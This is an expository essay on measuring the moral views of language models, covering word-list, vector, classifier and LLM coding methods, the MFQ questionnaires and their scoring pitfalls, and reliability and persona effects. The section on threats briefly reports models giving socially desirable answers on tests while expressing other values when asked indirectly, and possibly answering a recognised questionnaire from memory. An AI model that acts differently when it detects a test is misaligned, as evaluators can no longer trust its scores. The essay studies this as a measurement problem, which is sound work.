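*Whether it is a betrayal to report your brother depends on what he did.*

The loyalty word came from the user. Giving every model the same questions helps, but some models restate the question more than others.

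Stock safety phrases are another:

*I can't help with that, because it could cause serious harm.*

MFD 2.0 lists "harm" under care, so a model that often refuses requests or attaches warnings to everything will use many care words. If a stock phrase appears in fifty answers, a dictionary counts it fifty times, although it is still roughly one piece of evidence about the model. This is true even if the phrase expresses a concern about harm that the company trained the model to have.

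Chatbots also like to present both sides of a controversy:

*Some people see obedience as a virtue, and others see it as a danger.*

An even-handed answer can add to the authority score without the model taking any position. The same is true of an even-handed essay by a person, but many chatbots write this way by default on the moral questions that researchers ask them.

Finally, text length affects match counts as well as averages. In the Mformer paper's data, the number of dictionary matches correlated with text length at 0.59 for the MFD, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD. The eMFD's near-perfect correlation means that its words turn up at a nearly constant rate in any text. A high eMFD match count therefore mainly reflects the length of the answer, and any moral information has to come from the words' weights.

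Researchers can check for much of this with little effort. They can remove sentences that recur word for word across answers and have people read a sample and mark whether each passage supports or rejects the foundation, as Graham and colleagues did with the sermons.

### What other methods fix

Vector methods deal with the narrow vocabulary of a word list. Besides DDR, the main one is *FrameAxis* (2020), which Kirgis used on text written by language models. It starts from a pair of opposites, such as "happy" and "sad", and subtracts one word's vector from the other's:

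$$v_f = v_{w^+} - v_{w^-}.$$

The result is an axis from one pole to the other. Every word in a text has a position on it, including words that nobody put on a list. For a moral foundation, the poles would be virtue words and vice words. The method gives a text two scores. *Bias* is the average position of its words and shows which pole the vocabulary leans towards. *Intensity* shows how far the words lie from a baseline, in either direction. A text that uses strong words from both poles can therefore have a bias near zero but a high intensity, which the average alone would not show.

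But a lean towards the vice pole still doesn't show what stance a text takes. Someone who condemns cruelty has to use words like "cruel", which pull the text towards harm. FrameAxis also uses one fixed vector per word, so "fair" has the same vector in "trade fair" and "fair trial". It averages the words without regard to their order, so negation remains a problem.

One method in Stecker and Hopp's study, contextualized construct representation (CCR), compares sentences to questionnaire items. It represents whole sentences as vectors, so the surrounding words can affect the result. For the virtues, Stecker and Hopp used statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the standard test for people, and for the vices they used Clifford and colleagues' short scenes of wrongdoing. Of the six methods, CCR came closest by far to human coders' judgments of where the manifestos discussed traditional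 morality. CCR combines elements of the two ways of scoring a model, because it uses questionnaire items to score free text. But it measures only how similar a text is to an item, and a paragraph that argues against a statement can closely resemble it.

Another option is a better word list. Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) built *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* from crowd annotations, much like the eMFD, and found that it beat earlier dictionaries in most of ten validation analyses, on texts ranging from journal entries to presidential speeches. But it still scores words, and it follows a rival theory, morality as cooperation, which sorts morals by the kinds of cooperation they support, such as helping family or returning favours. Its categories therefore don't match those of a moral foundations questionnaire, which is a drawback when comparing a model's words with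 its questionnaire answers.

Trained classifiers use the whole passage. Mformer is a language model trained further on 87,135 short texts from Twitter, news articles and Reddit, which people had labelled with the foundations they contained. Its accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that a text containing a foundation scores higher than one that doesn't. Mformer beat existing methods by 4 to 12% on the kinds of text it was trained on, and by up to 17% on four other collections. Because it takes context into account, it should handle words with double meanings better, and it did not show the bias about mothers and fathers.

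Mformer is not designed to solve the stance problem. Its developers merged the virtue and vice labels and trained it to detect only whether a foundation is relevant, so a defence of obedience and an attack on it should both score high on authority. Its training texts also average about 27 words or word pieces, while a chatbot's answer may run to several hundred.

Classifiers can lose a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar text. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an older language model, to recognise foundations in tweets. They report F1, which combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. BERT scored 0.65 for authority on other tweets but 0.31 on Reddit comments, and its score for care fell from 0.75 to 0.43. Some of the drop may come from differences in how people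 labelled the two collections. Even so, anyone who applies a classifier to chatbot answers should first test it on a sample that people have labelled.

The remaining method is to have a language model code the text. It is the most flexible method because a researcher can ask directly whether a passage supports obedience, opposes it or merely reports what others think, which no word list can determine. But it is hard to know whether the model interprets the question as the researcher meant it.

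*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) reviews studies in which the wording of the prompt reversed the direction of the model's errors. When researchers asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each foundation, it found only about 15 of every 100 comments that people had marked as authority. When other researchers showed it all the foundations at once and asked which applied, it marked far too many comments as authority, and at most 19% of those detections were right. Those results come from different studies, but a third study found a similar reversal on a single set of texts, where adding worked examples to the prompt took a model from marking authority 96% more often than people did to marking it 38% less often. Results for care were stable throughout. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would probably do better, but authority is one of the foundations on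 which questionnaires and word counts most need comparing.

Pita argues more broadly that even agreement with human coders doesn't show that a model has identified a moral foundation, since it can reach the right label from words that usually go with it. He suggests breaking each foundation into smaller questions. For care, the coder would say whether the text mentions suffering or vulnerability, whether somebody's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes a position on it, and would quote the words behind each answer. A stated rule would then combine the answers. This would at least separate a plain report of an injury from a plea for the injured, but the paper doesn't test the method.

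Different coders can also disagree with one another. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of calls between company managers and financial analysts, using identical definitions, scales and instructions. On average, two models' rankings correlated at only 0.52. The correlation was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.32 for integrity, the measure closest to morality. Agreement was lowest, at 0.23, when the models had to count specific words such as names and dates and divide by the length of the text, so vague concepts were not the only cause of disagreement. Restricting the comparison to cases where both models reported high confidence did not improve agreement. Newer frontier models disagreed less, but some disagreement remained.

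These were business texts, so the numbers may not carry over to moral foundations, but the risk does. Chatbot answers add a second risk, because a model that codes its own answers, or those of a closely related model, may share the slant it is supposed to detect. Using several models from different companies as coders reduces both risks. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's data, the average of all seven models' scores ranked the transcripts reliably on ten of thirteen measures, but gave reliable score levels on only five. Researchers who use such a panel can therefore be more confident that one chatbot's answers show more concern for authority than another's than about how much concern either chatbot's answers show.

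## How a language model is given a moral questionnaire

Respondents to a questionnaire state their own position by picking a number, which avoids the difficulty of identifying a text's stance with a dictionary. But psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, who read the form once and answer every question. Giving one to a language model requires decisions that never come up with a human respondent, and each can change the score.

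### The MFQ-30, the MFQ-2 and the vignettes

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-30), which Graham and colleagues published in 2011, has 30 items, six for each of the five foundations. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) reprints the form. In the first half, respondents rate from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant") how relevant 15 considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. One care item is "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally". In the second half, they rate how far they agree with 15 statements, such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn."

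Two more questions check that respondents are paying attention, and don't count towards any foundation. An attentive person will rate "Whether or not someone was good at math" as irrelevant to morality and will agree that it is better to do good than to do bad.

The MFQ-2, the revision by Atari and colleagues, has 36 items, six each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the items, including this one for proportionality: "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money."

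Both questionnaires include items about the respondent's own life. One MFQ-2 item is about getting upset over inequality "in my country", and *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) lists "I am proud of my country's history" among the MFQ-30 loyalty items. If a chatbot gives that loyalty item the lowest rating because it has no country, its loyalty score falls even though it has expressed no view on whether people should be loyal.

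Clifford and colleagues' Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV) avoid this problem because respondents rate how wrong someone else's behaviour is. In one vignette, a girl laughs at a classmate who forgets her lines in the school play. In *MoralBench*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) count 132 vignettes in the full set and note that Clifford's team left out obviously political content. Kirgis used 116 of them. The vignettes measure how harshly someone condemns particular acts, while the MFQ-30 mostly concerns principles. A respondent can think authority matters a great deal and still see little wrong with a girl who takes the car after her curfew.

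### From prompt to score

Researchers must first choose between sending the items one at a time and sending the whole form at once. Kirgis sent every scene as a separate request, so that no answer could influence the next. People who fill in a questionnaire, however, remember their earlier answers and may try to be consistent.

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, tried sending the questions together and separately to six small models that anyone can download. When they sent all 32 together, only Google's Gemma 4 gave answers that their program could read with the scale in either direction, with 27 readable answers in one direction and 19 in the other. The three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave none. Andersen and Dichas therefore chose to send the questions separately, but answers from unconnected conversations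 can't show whether care and fairness scores rise together within a model, as they tend to in people.

The direction of the answer scale can also change a model's scores. The Norwegian form runs from 1 to 6. Andersen and Dichas also ran a reversed version, in which 1 meant the strongest agreement or relevance, and converted each answer *d* back to 7 − *d*. A model that answers according to the labels should get the same scores on both versions. Qwen3-8B passed the attention checks with a probability of 99% on the normal scale but only about 30% on the reversed one, which suggests that it was choosing digits by their position. Gemma 4 passed on both scales, but its squared distance from the average Norwegian, adjusted for how much Norwegians differ from one another, fell from 5.42 on the normal scale to 2.80 on the reversed one.

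Andersen and Dichas had no way to know which direction of the scale was closer to the truth, so they averaged the results from both. Averaging can also make meaningless answers resemble human ones. A model that answers "5" to every item, regardless of its content, would get 5 on the normal scale and 2 on the reversed one, an average of 3.5 per item or 21 per foundation. The Norwegian averages are 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity, so the model would score close to a typical Norwegian on these three foundations.

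The two attention-check questions catch such cases. Three of the six models failed them, although their flat answers had produced scores close to the human averages on every foundation. Of the Norwegian respondents, 92.2% passed. Many studies of models, including *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, omit these questions and so lose an easy way to check whether the model is responding to the content at all.

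Some researchers simplify the scale. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* reduced the answers in the agreement half of the MFQ-30 to 0 for "disagree" and 1 for "agree". Unless researchers rescale the two halves before adding them, the three agreement items for a foundation contribute at most 3 points, while the three relevance items contribute up to 15.

Ji and colleagues went further and had models answer "agree" or "disagree" to every item, then scored the answers against human averages. If *H* is the average human rating of a statement on the scale from 0 to 5, the model gets

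$$L = \begin{cases} H & \text{if it agrees} \\ 5 - H & \text{if it disagrees.} \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, a model scores higher on a foundation by rejecting a statement that supports it when most people don't endorse that statement. For example, people gave an average of 2.15 to a purity item about calling acts wrong because they are unnatural. A model that agrees with the item gets 2.15 points toward its purity score, and a model that rejects it gets 2.85. The totals therefore measure how closely a model sides with the human majority, not how strongly it endorses a foundation.

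The researcher then has to extract an answer. The obvious method is to search the model's text for a number, but this fails when the model writes something else. In Andersen and Dichas's study, two Norwegian models wrote short passages of prose when instructed to answer with a digit.

The alternative is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. Andersen and Dichas took the model's raw scores $z_1$ to $z_6$ for the six digits, ignored every other token, and converted the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

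$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{item score} = \sum_{k=1}^{6} k\,p_k.$$

Every item then gets a score without repeated runs, since the average of many sampled answers would converge on the same number. But this method also produces a score when the model would probably have refused. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of starting a refusal, a 6% chance of answering "4" and a 4% chance of answering "1". After rescaling, the digits have probabilities of 60% and 40%, so the item scores 2.8, and readers who see only that score can't tell that the model rarely answers the question.

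Small differences in the calculation also affect the score. Kirgis's formula takes a weighted average of the three most likely answers without rescaling their probabilities to add up to 100%. If a model assigns a probability of 60% to "4", 20% to "3" and 10% to "2", the formula gives 3.2. Dividing by the 90% that the three answers cover would give 3.56.

The last words of the prompt can also determine the answer. One of the Norwegian models nearly always picked "1" until Andersen and Dichas ended the prompt with the Norwegian for "Answer:". Other endings changed the size of the scores, though the foundations mostly stayed in a similar order.

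Token probabilities are also limited for models that reason before they answer, because a score based on the first token reflects only the model's response before any reasoning. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, switched reasoning off in all five models they tested for this reason. They note that models sometimes reach different conclusions when allowed to elaborate first.

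A researcher who reads the answers from the model's text can see refusals and needs a rule for handling them. Suppose a model's six care answers on the MFQ-30 are 5, 4, 5, 4, 3 and 5, which average 4.33. If the model refuses the item it would have rated 3 and the researcher averages the other five, its care score rises to 4.6.

| What happens to the sixth item | Average | Sum out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
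| The model answers 3 | 4.33 | 26 |
| The model refuses, and the researcher leaves the item out | 4.60 | 23 |
| The model refuses, and the researcher counts it as 0 | 3.83 | 23 |
| The model refuses, and the researcher fills in the midpoint, 2.5 | 4.25 | 25.5 |

The same refusal raises the average and lowers the sum, and both are common ways to score the questionnaire. If a study reports neither the number of refusals nor how it handled them, readers cannot tell how they affected the scores.

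Refusals cause more trouble when they cluster. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) collected moral ratings in nine languages. GPT-4o refused some of the Mandarin and Japanese scenes, and DeepSeek refused some of the Mandarin ones. The study flagged any combination with more than 20% refusals and averaged over the models that answered. Flagging helps, but the Mandarin average still covers a different mix of models from the English average, which could explain some of the gap between the two languages.

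A study also has to combine a model's repeated answers to an item into one number. If a model answers an item ten times and gives 5 six times and 2 four times, its average is 3.8 and its majority answer is 5. The majority answer is one the model gave, but it omits the disagreement among the answers. A study could show both by publishing how often the model gave each answer.

Averaging over different scenes and orders can produce a ranking that the model never gave. Wasson and colleagues showed pairs of vignettes to GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and asked which violation was worse. They used six sets of scenes, graded by severity, and presented each pair in both orders. They split care violations into emotional and physical harm and included liberty, which made seven principles to rank.

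Swapping the order of the two scenes changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. With one set, Grok ranked physical harm first in one order and second from last in the other. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all the sets and orders, the choices of four of the five models formed a ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from a single set and order.

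The last step is to combine the items into foundation scores, either as a sum or as an average. Comparing scores on different scales can mislead. Sums on the English form run from 0 to 30, but the Norwegian scale starts at 1, so its sums run from 6 to 36. The Norwegian care average of 26.7 is therefore equivalent to 20.7 on the English form.

### Aksoy's study in eight languages

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2025), for example, Meltem Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, repeating the questionnaire 100 times for each model in each language. If every run produced all 36 answers, there would be 3,600 answers per model in each language and 115,200 in total.

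The purpose was to find out whether a model's moral answers change with the language of the prompt. According to Andersen and Dichas's summary of the results, the moral profiles did depend on the language, and models differed in how closely their profiles across languages followed Western or English-speaking norms. Andersen and Dichas took this as a reason to test models on a Norwegian questionnaire and compare them with Norwegian respondents, rather than translate results from English.

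A hundred repeats is far more than the ten that many studies use, and it makes a real difference to random error. If a model's answers to an item have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of their average is

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.25 \quad\text{with ten repeats, and}\quad \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.08 \quad\text{with a hundred.}$$

A foundation score averages six such items, and its standard error after a hundred repeats is about 0.03. A difference of 0.1 between Farsi and English would then be very unlikely to come from sampling alone.

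Repetition doesn't remove errors introduced by translation, however. If one of the six loyalty items sounds a little warmer in Farsi and draws ratings one point higher, the Farsi loyalty score rises by a sixth of a point, which is five times the standard error. Researchers can therefore use this design to establish that the answers differ between languages, but it is much harder to show that a moral outlook differs, particularly when the gaps are small. It would help to check whether all six items for a foundation move in the same direction.

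Language is also a poor measure of culture, as Hämmerl and colleagues found with older multilingual models, and people in many different countries speak Arabic or Spanish. All four models are now old, so we can learn little about current chatbots from Aksoy's specific profiles, but it is still hard to separate language from outlook.

### The usual pattern and its exceptions

The most common finding across studies is that models put care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. The models Kirgis tested differed from Americans in this direction, most of all on loyalty. Gemma 4, released in 2026, also fits the pattern. It scored about 33 out of 36 on both care and fairness, roughly six points above the Norwegian averages, but scored close to Norwegians on loyalty, authority and purity.

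People show this order as well. Norwegians average about 27 on care and fairness and between 20 and 22 on the binding foundations. The gap between the two groups of foundations is larger in Gemma 4, at about 11 points compared with 5 for people. Gemma 4 rated the individualizing foundations higher than people did, while Kirgis's models also rated the binding ones lower.

The pattern also appears in models from companies outside the United States. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave models the MFQ-2 and questions from the World Values Survey, and concluded that American values persist in Chinese models.

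Two Qwen models are exceptions in Andersen and Dichas's study. Qwen3-14B scored 26.7 on purity, well above the Norwegian score of 20.0 and about level with the human scores for care and fairness. The smaller Qwen3-8B exceeded the human purity score by a similar amount but scored lower than people on care. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) also reported exceptions, with models putting more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. Those models are older than most of the others here, and companies have since changed how they train chatbots, so the result may no longer hold for current ones.

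Results from forced choices fit less neatly with the usual summary that models favour care and fairness. Wasson and colleagues consider their averaged rankings consistent with earlier findings of that preference, but purity came second or third of the seven principles in all four rankings, always ahead of fairness, and emotional harm was near the bottom.

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) tested ten models, six of them from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5. Each model made about 1,700 choices between pairs of single acts linked to the foundations. The paper converted these choices into ratings using Elo, the system that ranks chess players by whom they beat. Authority had the highest average rating in eight models and loyalty in the other two. Purity was last in all ten, and care was second from last on average.

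The differences were small. Authority averaged 1019 and care 994, and on the usual chess rating scale a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the time. Both forced-choice studies tested GPT-5.2, and purity ranked second of seven in one and last of five in the other. The studies used different acts and presented the choice differently, so these two results need not contradict each other. But they make it risky to describe "GPT-5.2's view of purity" without naming the test.

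One reason for the disagreement may be that ratings and choices measure different things. A model can rate both cruelty and disobedience "extremely wrong" on a questionnaire, but a forced choice makes it rank one above the other. Ratings, including those in Abdulhai and colleagues' early work on GPT-3, support the familiar order of the foundations much more strongly than choices do.

### A model's own ratings and its predictions about people

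All the scores so far come from asking a model for its own ratings. Researchers also ask models to predict how other people would answer, and reports sometimes confuse the two. If a chatbot rates purity 1 and predicts that the average Moroccan would rate it 4, the first answer concerns how strongly the chatbot endorses purity, and the second concerns what it knows about Morocco. The prediction can be wrong in a way that the chatbot's own rating can't, because it can be compared with Moroccans' actual ratings.

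The largest test of such predictions is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. Graham and Atari also worked on the moral foundations questionnaires. The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries who rated statements on the six foundations of the MFQ-2. The team reweighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes, according to Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026).

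They then had versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o estimate how the average person in each country would answer the same questions on the same scale from 1 to 5. In each of six complete runs, they asked the 36 questions ten times for each of the 48 countries, which gave 103,680 estimates in total.

To get a single error for each country, the team calculated the Euclidean distance between the estimated and the real averages:

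$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{f=1}^{6} (m_f - h_f)^2},$$

where $m_f$ is the model's estimate for foundation $f$ and $h_f$ is the human average. If a model guesses 0.3 too low on all six foundations, the distance is 0.73. It is also 0.73 if the model guesses 0.3 too high on all of them, so the team needed the separate foundation scores to see the direction of the errors.

The models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates of care and authority were too high for Western nations, and their estimates of equality and purity were too low for most nations. The estimates were furthest from people's actual scores in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Atari suggested to Dolan that estimates may be better for countries with a freer press, such as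 the Netherlands and Sweden.

To check whether English prompts caused the error, the team used translated surveys to collect new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concern of people outside the West. Llama and Gemini models went through similar tests. A separate comparison, based on the theory of morality as cooperation and data from 63 countries, showed the same kind of error.

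That is strong evidence that these models misjudged non-Western populations in a consistent direction, but weaker evidence about why. One possible reason is that Western text dominates the training data, and Atari also points to the training that makes a chatbot polite and inoffensive. Some of the error might come from differences in how people use rating scales. If respondents in one country are more likely to choose the top of the scale for any statement, a model that doesn't account for this will seem to underestimate all their moral concerns. The human samples were also collected online, so they may lean towards educated and well-connected people. The GPT models are several generations old, so it is unclear how much current ones have improved.

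In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail advises social scientists not to replace human participants with language models. The study supports this advice for the models it tested. It doesn't show that the models' own ratings of purity would be lower than Moroccans' ratings, because the researchers didn't ask the models for their own ratings.

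Persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a given kind of person, make it harder to separate self-rating from prediction. Andersen and Dichas told their models to answer as an adult Norwegian picked at random for a survey, without giving any foundation scores. The answers took the form of self-ratings but were closer to predictions of what a Norwegian would tick. With this prompt, Gemma 4's squared distance from the Norwegian average fell by 44%, and Qwen3-14B's by 62%. The prompt also described the respondent's moral outlook as "moderate", so some of the improvement may have come from milder answers rather than from knowledge of Norway.

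## How stable and meaningful a model's questionnaire answers are

Psychologists check a questionnaire's reliability and validity in people before they rely on it. The MFQ-30 has a mixed record even with people, which limits how much we can expect from it with a chatbot.

### The record in people

Each foundation score combines six items, so a person's answers to the six should be high or low together. Cronbach's alpha measures how far this is true. If a scale has $k$ items with similar spread, and the average correlation between two of them is $\bar r$, then

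$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}.$$

Cronbach's alpha is 0 when items are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Psychologists usually want at least 0.70. Andersen and Dichas compared their models with 1,282 Norwegians, whose answers had an alpha of 0.72 for purity, 0.71 for loyalty, 0.68 for authority, 0.64 for fairness and 0.62 for care. With six items, an alpha of 0.71 corresponds to an average correlation between items of only 0.29, so a person's rating of one loyalty item only weakly predicts their rating of another.

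Alphas in other samples are similar or lower, with some exceptions. In an American and Indian sample of 840 people, Atari and colleagues found alphas of 0.66 for care, 0.64 for fairness and 0.86 for purity. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a 20-item short form to 1,496 students in Belgium and got alphas between 0.41 and 0.53. Shorter scales tend to have lower alphas, but cutting the Norwegian loyalty scale to four items would lower its alpha only to about 0.62. *Moral Foundations' Methodological Foundations*, a review of 539 works that used the questionnaire, found that only 61% of the studies reported alpha.

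The five scores should also differ from one another, and in Norway they barely do within each group. The binding foundations correlated with each other at 0.64 to 0.67, and care with fairness at 0.61. Unreliable measurement lowers correlations, and the standard correction for this divides by the square root of the two alphas multiplied together. For loyalty and authority it gives

$$\frac{0.67}{\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.68}} \approx 0.96,$$

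and for care and fairness about 0.97. Correlations between the two groups were much lower, at 0.08 to 0.37. These answers therefore distinguish individualizing from binding concerns quite well, but give little reason to treat loyalty and authority as separate quantities.

Factor analysis tests the grouping of items directly, often using the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a proposed grouping reproduces the correlations between items than a model with no correlations. The conventional standard is 0.95. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, note that the five-factor model reached only 0.824 in the data that Graham and colleagues published with the questionnaire, although another index of fit was adequate. Later studies of the full-length questionnaire mostly found values between 0.68 and 0.85. Zakharin and Bates (2024), amending their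 table of results in *Correction*, noted that three factors fit best in one British study.

Part of the trouble may be that the MFQ-30 mixes ratings of relevance with ratings of agreement. *Testing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire within a Muslim society* (Akhtar, Francis and colleagues, 2023) found two factors in the answers of 370 young adults in Pakistan, and these separated the two question formats rather than any moral concerns. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* found a more favourable result across 30 societies, with a CFI of 0.94, but according to Zakharin and Bates it used only the relevance items.

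Zakharin and Bates got a good fit in five samples totaling 11,496 people by revising the set of foundations. They split loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and separated purity from sanctity. They also added a general factor that could reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

Atari and colleagues responded to such criticisms with the MFQ-2. Besides splitting fairness, they dropped the relevance format, which had lowered internal consistency, and replaced the agreement scale. They also wanted a questionnaire that worked across countries. Atari had earlier found that Iranians and Americans used the MFQ-30 so differently that their raw scores couldn't be compared directly. PsyPost reports that the new scales' reliabilities across 19 nations ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 on omega, a measure similar to alpha. Researchers who give models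 the MFQ-30, often because more human data exist for it, are using the weaker questionnaire.

### Five threats in models

Alpha depends on differences between respondents, so it can't be calculated from one set of answers by one model. Researchers instead vary something that shouldn't affect the scores and check whether it does.

The order of the answer options is the simplest thing to change. Reversing the Norwegian scale showed that Qwen3-8B was probably choosing digits by position. Ye and colleagues describe similar cases, including models that favour any option labelled "A" and a study of political surveys in which the answers became statistically random after correction for position. In personality tests, some models agreed with both a statement and its opposite. The MFQ-30 offers little protection against this, because a higher rating on any scored item raises the score for its foundation.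 A model that agrees with everything will therefore score high on all five foundations.

Rewording is harder to test because a new wording may change the meaning. Andersen and Dichas tried a mild version by changing the ending of the prompt. They used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, to measure how similarly each model ranked the foundations across four endings. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.96 and NorMistral-7B 0.76, but these scores are weak evidence of meaningful answers because both models failed the attention check. Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly answered "5" whatever the question, and tiny differences in its probabilities were enough to produce a stable ranking. Results for larger models are mixed. Ye and colleagues cite some work in which values stayed consistent across paraphrases, and other work in which small changes to the prompt shifted the answers systematically.

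Random variation between runs is the easiest problem to deal with, since a researcher can repeat the question or lower the *temperature*, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. But a low temperature can also make a weak preference look strong. If a model gives "4" a probability of 60% and "2" a probability of 40% at a temperature of 1, then at 0.1 it will answer "4" about 98% of the time.

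The MFQ-30 has been freely available for well over a decade, and hundreds of studies have used it, so a model's training text probably includes the items, the scoring key and many descriptions of how liberals and conservatives answer. The model could reproduce a familiar profile on the questionnaire without applying it elsewhere. Researchers can write new items, but Ye and colleagues warn that these may capture the concept less well, and that few studies check whether they do.

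The purpose of a questionnaire item can be obvious even when the item is new. For example, the socially desirable answer to the MFQ-30 item "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" is easy to guess without having seen the questionnaire. In studies that Ye and colleagues review, models shifted their answers to personality tests towards socially desirable traits. They also avoided endorsing values such as hedonism when asked directly, but expressed them when asked indirectly. For moral foundations, this bias probably inflates scores for care and fairness, the two foundations on which models usually score highest.

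### Telling a disposition from a recognised test

A model may answer a moral questionnaire consistently because it has a stable disposition, such as a tendency to give authority roughly the same weight wherever authority matters. It may also do so because it recognises the questionnaire and produces the answers that usually go with one. Repeating the published form can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict the same answers every time.

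New test material can help show whether a model has a moral disposition or only recognises the questionnaire. Suppose a model rates respect for authority at 1 out of 5 on the MFQ-30. If the rating reflects a disposition, the model should also reject unfamiliar statements that favour obedience, accept ones that oppose it, and give authority little weight when a user asks whether to follow a manager's silly rule. If the model only recognises the test, its rating should stay low on familiar items but change on unfamiliar ones. Hiding the moral question in a request that doesn't look like a test also helps.

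Changing the model also helps show what its questionnaire scores measure. If a change lowers the authority score by altering a disposition, it should affect the model's answers to all six authority items and the authority vignettes, as well as its advice to the user with the silly rule. The purity and care scores will fall too if the change only teaches the model to pick lower digits.

None of this requires the disposition to be fixed. According to studies that Zakharin and Bates cite, people's own foundation scores are not very stable over time, and their political attitudes may shape those scores more than the reverse.

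### Robustness and susceptibility under personas

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, separated random variation from the effect of a persona prompt. They gave each of 15 models from six families 100 persona descriptions and asked every MFQ-30 item ten times per persona at a temperature of 0.1, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

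Let $\mu_{pq}$ be a model's average answer to question $q$ when it plays persona $p$, and $\sigma_{pq}$ the standard deviation of its ten answers. *Moral robustness* is the inverse of the average standard deviation over all personas and questions:

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq}.$$

Here $|P|$ is the number of personas and $|Q|$ the number of questions. *Moral susceptibility* measures how far the average answers differ between personas. For each question it takes the standard deviation of those averages around their mean $\bar\mu_q$, then averages over questions:

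$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\tau_q, \qquad \tau_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p}(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q)^2}.$$

For example, a model might always rate a purity item 5 when it plays a priest and always 1 when it plays an anarchist. Its answers never vary within a persona, so its robustness is infinite. Its susceptibility on that item is 2, which is high for a scale from 0 to 5.

| Model | Robustness *R* | Average standard deviation (1/*R*) | Susceptibility *S* |
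|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

The most robust model scored 33 times higher than the least robust, but taking the inverse exaggerates the gap. Even DeepSeek V3's answers typically varied by less than a third of a point. Robustness also covers only repeated sampling of the same prompt, so a model could have the highest *R* in the table and still change its answers when someone reverses the scale.

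Costa and colleagues found no relationship between robustness and susceptibility across models (a correlation of −0.03). Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness, so they infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the stage at which a company turns a text predictor into an assistant. This is plausible, although models from one company also share much of their earlier training. Because susceptibility varied little and showed no significant family pattern, they attribute it to earlier training. The evidence for this is thinner, since family still accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, and 15 models are too few to rule out a real family effect.

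High susceptibility to personas isn't necessarily a fault, since a model told to play a priest ought to answer differently from one told to play an anarchist. But the effect can be large enough to interfere with measurement. Without a persona, the models averaged 1.95 on purity, and individual models ranged from 0.83 to 3.52. One persona description raised the average to 4.40, a shift nearly as large as the gap between the highest and lowest models. Any unnoticed hint in a prompt about who is speaking could therefore obscure the differences a study wants to measure.

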